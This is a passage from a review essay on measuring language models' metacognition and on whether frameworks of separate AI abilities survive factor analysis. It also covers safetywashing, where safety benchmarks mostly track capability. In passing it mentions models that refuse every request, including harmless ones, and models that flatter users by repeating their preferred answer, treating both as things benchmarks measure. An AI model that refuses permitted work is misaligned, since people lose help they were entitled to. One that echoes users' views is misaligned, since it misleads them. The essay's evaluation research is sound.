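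Many models were somewhat more likely to answer in the game, rather than delegate, when they had answered correctly the first time, but the relationship was weak. After adjusting for clues such as a question's topic and length, the correlation was never above about 0.3. For some models, the probabilities they assigned to each option gave a more sensitive measure of how undecided they were. In the best model, this indecision correlated at nearly 0.5 with the decision to delegate. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to score higher than either member alone, by 5 percentage points on one set of questions and 9 on another.

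The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would have answered. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. It should then choose a different answer. Ackerman compared this with a neutral version, in which the model was told that its answer had been lost. After allowing for how often models changed their answers in the neutral version, they changed them at best about half as often as they should have. Only three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, had results on both sets of questions that simpler strategies, such as adding randomness, couldn't explain.

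Newer and more capable models tended to do better in both games, as we would expect if metacognition were tied to general capability. But some models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did worse in the Delegate Game than their general capability would suggest. The two games also favoured different models. Ackerman suggests that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging confidence, and a rarer one. If so, metacognition itself might not be a single ability.

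#### How the measure changes the result

Metacognition scores also depend on how a model reports its confidence. The usual measure is the chance that a model gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means no self-knowledge. In *CogBattery*, models' stated confidence scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.71 for people. The probability a model assigned to each answer, which was available for 41 of the models, scored 0.76. Most of these models therefore had better information about their errors than their stated confidence showed.

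Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, studied 33 models and found a similar dependence on how confidence was measured. Some models failed when they answered yes-or-no questions about their confidence but did well when they rated it, while three Gemma 3 models showed the reverse. Cacioli also compared successive models on the same questions. Monitoring itself improved from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 and 4.7. The score also rose from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, but this was because the newer model no longer made certain errors. Without the comparison on the same questions, this improvement in knowledge would have looked like better metacognition.

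Scoring mistakes can also look like abilities. In an earlier version of Cacioli's study, the scoring software had filled in a default of 50 for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 confidence values, and the study described the model as having an unusual metacognitive profile.

#### A factor analysis with the table turned round

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied factor analysis directly to models' confidence. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 questions from each. In the studies described so far, the models are the observations and the tests are the variables. Here the questions are the observations and the models are the variables, so a strong factor means that the models agree about which questions look hard, not that some models have more metacognition than others.

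Suppose model A predicts that it can answer questions 1, 2 and 3 but not 4, and model B predicts that it can answer only question 1. Their predictions fit a single scale of difficulty, on which B has a stricter cut-off. But if A then gets questions 1 to 3 right and 4 wrong, while B gets question 1 wrong and the rest right, all of A's predictions were correct and none of B's were. A table of such predictions can therefore yield one factor even when the models differ greatly in metacognition.

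On a set of general-knowledge questions, the first factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in the models' confidence. In a separate analysis of correct answers, the first factor accounted for about 68%. The questions' positions on the two factors had a correlation of 0.59, which fell to 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The models tended to have low confidence on the same questions, but this shared pattern only roughly predicted which ones they would get wrong.

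To look for self-knowledge specific to each model, Moran and Whiting took every pair of models and asked whether the more confident one was more likely to be right. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average was 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for school mathematics. The small effect in general knowledge disappeared among models with similar overall accuracy. In mathematics, the effect came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the models with this training often just solved it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, although how a model reached its judgement might not matter to someone choosing which model to trust with a problem.

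In six of seven comparisons, the average confidence of all 20 models also predicted a model's errors better than that model's own repeated judgements. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the group average scored 0.75 and the model's own judgements scored 0.62.

These findings can be reconciled with Ackerman's, because a model that delegates the questions that are hard for most models will do fairly well in the Delegate Game without any information specific to itself. Ackerman adjusted for visible features of the questions and, for some models, for the model's own estimates of how many people would know the answer, but not for how other language models did on the same questions. Adding that adjustment would show how much of the effect is specific to each model.

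#### Declining to answer

Knowing which answers are likely to be wrong is different from being willing to withhold them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports how often models guess on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test. The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

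Two models with equal self-knowledge could produce rates as far apart as those of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap doesn't by itself show that Gemini 4 Argon knows its limits far better. For example, two such models might each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and separate what they know from what they don't with a $d'$ of 1.5, but one might answer unless it is very doubtful while the other declines unless it is fairly sure.

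| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers readily | 48 | 30 | 22 | 58% |
| Declines readily | 24 | 3 | 73 | 4% |

The cautious model makes a tenth as many errors, but it leaves unanswered 26 questions that it could have answered correctly. Which model is more useful depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Ackerman's results suggest that a developer's training affects this cut-off. Four OpenAI models, each tested in four formats, were significantly biased towards answering questions themselves in 15 of the 16 cases. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. Some models tended to delegate the right questions but delegated too often or too rarely to gain any accuracy.

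The guessing rates also differ about fifteenfold among models that are all near the top in general capability, so general capability alone can't explain the differences. To tell whether self-knowledge also contributes, we would need to know how many of the declined questions each model could have answered. Ackerman gets much of this information by asking each model all the questions before giving it the option to delegate.

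## How to reinterpret a framework of separate abilities if its factors collapse

Even with better tests, language models' scores on theory of mind, abstract reasoning and metacognition might still rise and fall together. Factor analysis would then find no separate factors for these abilities, an outcome we can call factor collapse. This matters most for frameworks that measure progress towards AGI with a list of abilities.

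### Four frameworks and what they assume

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several building blocks at once. Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report a profile, with no total score, showing what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

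This procedure doesn't require ten separate factors. The DeepMind researchers write that the building blocks "interact, overlap, work together, and build on one another", and a composite should correlate with its components by design. Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three factors among 29 language models. The researchers still ask for tasks that isolate each faculty, and they list doubts about construct validity (how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure) as a source of uncertainty in a profile. They assume that the faculties are distinct functions and don't test whether AI systems differ on them separately. Few data existed for such a test. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, offered prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation, including metacognition and social cognition.

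*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, and an AI that scored 100 would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
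| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call these abilities "deeply interdependent", so they don't assume independent factors. But they assume that a list of abilities derived from factor analyses of people also suits AI. Scores from two models aren't enough to test this, because any correlation across two data points is 1, −1 or undefined. Justifying the total score requires only a judgement that each domain matters. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading", and they recommend reporting the profile of domain scores as well.

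Hendrycks and colleagues put theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning, next to induction, so finding that it isn't distinct from reasoning would leave their ten domains unchanged. DeepMind's closest heading is social cognition, which it treats as a separate faculty. DeepMind also lists metacognition as a building block. Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for metacognition, and their closest entry is avoiding made-up facts when retrieving memories.

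Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the domains equally. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points from those two domains. A system that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed also gets nine points from its two, although being unable to retain anything new is a more basic failure than being slow.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the domain scores but combines them so that uneven profiles lose points. For $n$ scores $s_i$, the formula is

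$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalized mean is the ordinary average when $p = 1$, the geometric mean when $p = 0$, and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. Scores of 90 and 50 give 70, 67 and 64 respectively, while two scores of 70 give 70 each time. The final measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

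Fourati makes "no assumptions about the underlying ontology", so the measure works with any list of abilities, and they don't have to be separate factors. Fourati justifies the penalty partly by arguing that human abilities form a positive manifold and therefore reinforce one another. But a positive manifold has several possible causes, so it doesn't show that a weak ability holds back the others. The penalty also depends heavily on how the formula handles zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a millionth of full marks, which gives 16%. Substituting 1% of full marks would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the final measure from 24% to about 36%.

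ADeLe (annotated demand levels) starts from the questions instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, including logical reasoning, metacognition and "mind modelling"; five cover fields of knowledge; and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A language model rated 16,108 questions on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The story of Sally's marble, for instance, might rate 4 on mind modelling and 0 on quantitative reasoning. The researchers then measured how often each of 15 models succeeded at each level and summarised the results as an ability profile. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict failure and attribute it to the second ability.

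ADeLe starts with an assumed list of abilities, which don't have to be separate factors. Zhou and colleagues describe a model's profile as "completely independent of other LLMs", whereas a factor can be defined only across a population of models. The moderate correlations they report between the scales are across questions, not across models. ADeLe's success at prediction doesn't show that the abilities are separate factors either. If every model failed more often on questions with high mathematical demands, the ratings would help predict failures even if the models differed on only one dimension.

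### What a perfect correlation leaves unchanged

Suppose three models take two tests on which people average 60, with a standard deviation of 15 and a normal distribution.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Human percentile, test 1 | Human percentile, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 50 | 98 | 25 |
| Q | 80 | 40 | 91 | 9 |
| R | 70 | 30 | 75 | 2 |

The two tests correlate at 1, so one factor accounts for every difference between the models. Yet all three models are weaker on the second test. Difficulty doesn't explain the 40-point gap, because people find the two tests equally hard. The models outperform most people on the first test and fall below most people on the second. A profile like DeepMind's would therefore still be meaningful if all the factors collapsed into one.

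The three models above share the same jagged pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and one factor describes them perfectly. They are a counterexample to the ADeLe Team's argument, in a 2026 essay defending its method, that it is inconsistent to call language models' abilities "jagged" while accepting that the models have only one to three underlying capabilities. Jaggedness counts against a single factor only if the pattern differs between models, as when one model is better at mathematics and another at coding.

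The essay also makes a stronger objection, that factor analysis can't detect a capability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, and both of the models they tested scored zero on it. If every model in a sample scored zero, the test couldn't correlate with anything, and an analyst would have to drop it.

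Correlated abilities can also be different functions that respond to different kinds of training. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while scores for logical reasoning and mind modelling were higher in models that reason at length before answering. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 15 models in three families. If developers usually made models larger and trained them to reason at the same time, knowledge and mind modelling would correlate strongly. A developer who wanted to improve only one of them would still need to know which method to use.

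### Whether the human structure should transfer at all

Defenders of these frameworks could reply that a factor structure found in people need not appear in AI. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls it "an open question" whether theories of human abilities transfer to AI systems. Ying and colleagues want evaluators who assume a particular factor structure for a set of tests to check that it holds for the models they are testing.

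They also distinguish human-level from human-like systems. A human-level system performs as well as people, possibly by quite different means, while a human-like one also shares people's errors and uncertainties. DeepMind and Hendrycks et al. are asking about human-level performance, so they can justify each ability on their lists on the grounds that people have it and it is useful, whether or not AI models differ along the same dimensions as people. But if they do, they can no longer cite a century of factor analysis as evidence that their lists divide AI abilities correctly.

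The clearest failures of transfer so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study that gave three language models a standard questionnaire for five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't group into the five human factors. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites similar findings and concludes that the dimensions on which people differ "may not transfer cleanly to LLMs". Agreeing with everything is much less of a problem on ability tests, which have right answers, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning or memory.

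Even matching factors wouldn't make human and AI scores equivalent. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, a 2025 position paper, argues that researchers must first test measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in both groups. Write a score as $\tau + \lambda\theta$, where $\theta$ is ability, $\lambda$ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and $\tau$ is the score at an ability of zero. Suppose that on a theory-of-mind test, $\lambda$ is 10 for people and models, but $\tau$ is 50 for people and 70 for models because the models have read similar stories in training. A model with an ability of 0 and a person with an ability of 2 would then both score 70. The factor structure would look the same in both groups, but the model's human percentile, though correct for its test score, would greatly overstate its theory of mind.

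### If one factor fits

To conclude that the abilities collapse into one factor, we would need good tests of each ability, in several formats, that still failed to separate them. The evidence already points towards such a collapse for knowledge and reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" correlated with each other about as strongly as benchmarks that shared a label. Summarisation was the only ability clearly separate from the others.

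Desai and colleagues also predicted answers to individual questions, estimating either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved the predictions less for pairs of one knowledge and one reasoning benchmark than for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. They raised the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one by 0.011 for the first kind of pair and by 0.016 for the second. However, Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor first, so they could have missed smaller group factors.

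If the factors collapse into one, the names of abilities should describe tasks. It would still be useful to say that a model answers 80% of the theory-of-mind questions. Calling theory of mind the model's strength would require a comparison with people, because no model would do better at it than its other scores predict, apart from whatever is specific to the test.

The weights given to each ability would hardly affect how models rank by total score. Suppose ten abilities vary equally and every pair correlates at 0.8. If one ability's weight rises from 10% to 50% and the others share the remaining half equally, the new total correlates at 0.98 with the old one. The weights would still affect how close a model's total is to 100%. Giving memory storage half the weight would cut GPT-5's total from 57% to 32% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. Arguments about weights would then be about what AGI requires,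 which correlations can't settle.

Separate thresholds should stay too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before or after AGI. If a developer requires extra safeguards at 60 on either test in the three-model example, every model reaches the threshold on the first test and none reaches it on the second. A general score could serve as an early warning, but it could miss a model that exceeds a threshold. Suppose a cyberattack test correlates at 0.9 with a general index and has a standard deviation of 15 points. Predictions from the index would have a standard error of 6.5 points, so a model with a predicted score of 50 would have about a 6% chance of exceeding 60.

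Another test of the same kind would add little to a ranking. Developers could still justify one if it is hard enough to separate the best models, compares models with people, or directly detects a dangerous capability.

### If the factors form a hierarchy

If the factors form a hierarchy, evaluators should report a model's score on the general factor, g, and then how far each ability departs from what g predicts. Desai and colleagues similarly suggest that future work subtract the first principal component from every benchmark before comparing labels. Suppose a hypothetical model is one standard deviation above average on g. For simplicity, suppose also that we know g exactly and that each ability score has a reliability of 0.90.

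| Ability | Correlation with g | Expected score | Actual score | Departure | Reliability of departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | 0.47 |
| Theory of mind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.72 |
| Metacognition | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | +0.8 | 0.84 |

The model is better than average at theory of mind but worse than its general ability predicts. However, an ability score with a reliability of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.32, so the 95% margin of error for each departure from the predicted score is about ±0.62. Only the departure for metacognition is clearly different from zero.

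Departures are less reliable than the scores they come from because subtracting g removes real differences and leaves all the measurement error. If an ability correlates with g at $c$ and its test has reliability rel, then

$$\text{reliability of departure} = \frac{\text{rel} - c^2}{1 - c^2}$$

For abstract reasoning, the reliability of the departure from g is (0.90 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.47. Raising it to 0.80 would take a test with a reliability of 0.96, which would need nearly three times as many questions of the same quality. Uncertainty about g makes the problem worse. The group factors in Hardy and colleagues' bifactor analysis are also departures from g, and most of them had low reliabilities.

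The names of abilities would then need a qualifier, since "metacognition" could mean the whole ability or only the part that g doesn't predict. A total score would be a fair summary of g if the departures were reported beside it. Thresholds should apply to the whole ability, because a risk that depends on theory of mind would depend on the model's overall level of it. A model three standard deviations above average on g, with the same −0.4 departure in theory of mind, would still be two standard deviations above average in theory of mind. New tests would be most useful for abilities that g predicts poorly or that have too few tests to show a group factor.

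### If the factors correlate without one general factor

Abilities could also form several correlated groups that no single factor explains. Separate names would then be justified because models would differ along several dimensions, though the current labels or number of abilities might need to change. For example, if the three memory domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' list formed one factor, merging them and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65%, but GPT-4's only from 27% to 29%. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because the total depends on how finely the list divides each ability.

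The labels also need checking. In Desai and colleagues' data, a shared scoring format predicted a strong correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared label did, especially when another language model graded the answers. Some of the apparent factors could therefore reflect how the benchmarks are scored rather than separate abilities.

An average can also hide the most important differences between models. For instance, scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones correlate negatively. If the correlation is −0.7 and the two scores have the same standard deviation, their average has a standard deviation 39% as large. A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing would both average 50%. Evaluators should report such scores separately and set a threshold for each.

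To justify a new test, its designers should show that it correlates more strongly with tests of the ability it is meant to measure than with tests of anything else. Desai and colleagues checked this for BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model could miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ as the only bias result for a new model.

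### If the factors are independent

Capability benchmarks correlate positively, so they can't be fully independent, but some pairs of safety factors nearly are. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a factor for truthfulness and one for strictness in refusing had a correlation of only 0.01.

If the abilities turned out to be independent, that would be the best evidence that their names mark real differences between models. The total score would also depend heavily on the choice of weights. Raising one of ten weights from 10% to 50% would produce a total that correlates at only 0.60 with the old one. A total could still be useful if all its parts matter for the same decision. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's health that need not correlate. But users of an AI total would have to justify the weights by what they need from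 a model. They would also need a direct test for every threshold, because a model's score on one ability wouldn't indicate whether it was close to a threshold on another. A test of an ability missing from the list would be especially valuable, because the existing scores couldn't predict its results.

### Safety tests that turned out to measure capability

Researchers have already had to reinterpret one set of labels this way. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything other than general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used the first principal component of the results, which explained 71% of the variance, as a capability score. Then they computed the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

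| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

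A component that explains 71% of the variance has a typical correlation of $\sqrt{0.71} = 0.84$ with the benchmarks it comes from. ETHICS and TruthfulQA were therefore almost as closely tied to capability as the capability benchmarks were. Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they called safetywashing. Their middling correlations are less certain. They counted correlations below 0.40 as "low", but with 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7.

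The result could also depend on the scoring rule. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match its accuracy and is therefore close to metacognition. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.24, where lower is better. Anyone who used the Brier score to compare models' metacognition would mostly be measuring how much the models know.

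Later studies found mixed results. Desai and colleagues found that scores on ethics benchmarks still largely track capability, while scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour get worse as capability rises. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in eight safety benchmarks, compared with 77% for three factors, so the data don't support a single "safety" score.

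In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found the same dependence on scoring in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Among 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. On the benchmark's official score, answering "unsafe" every time would also have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer who adds a test to a framework should therefore check the correlation with general capability separately for each of the test's scores.
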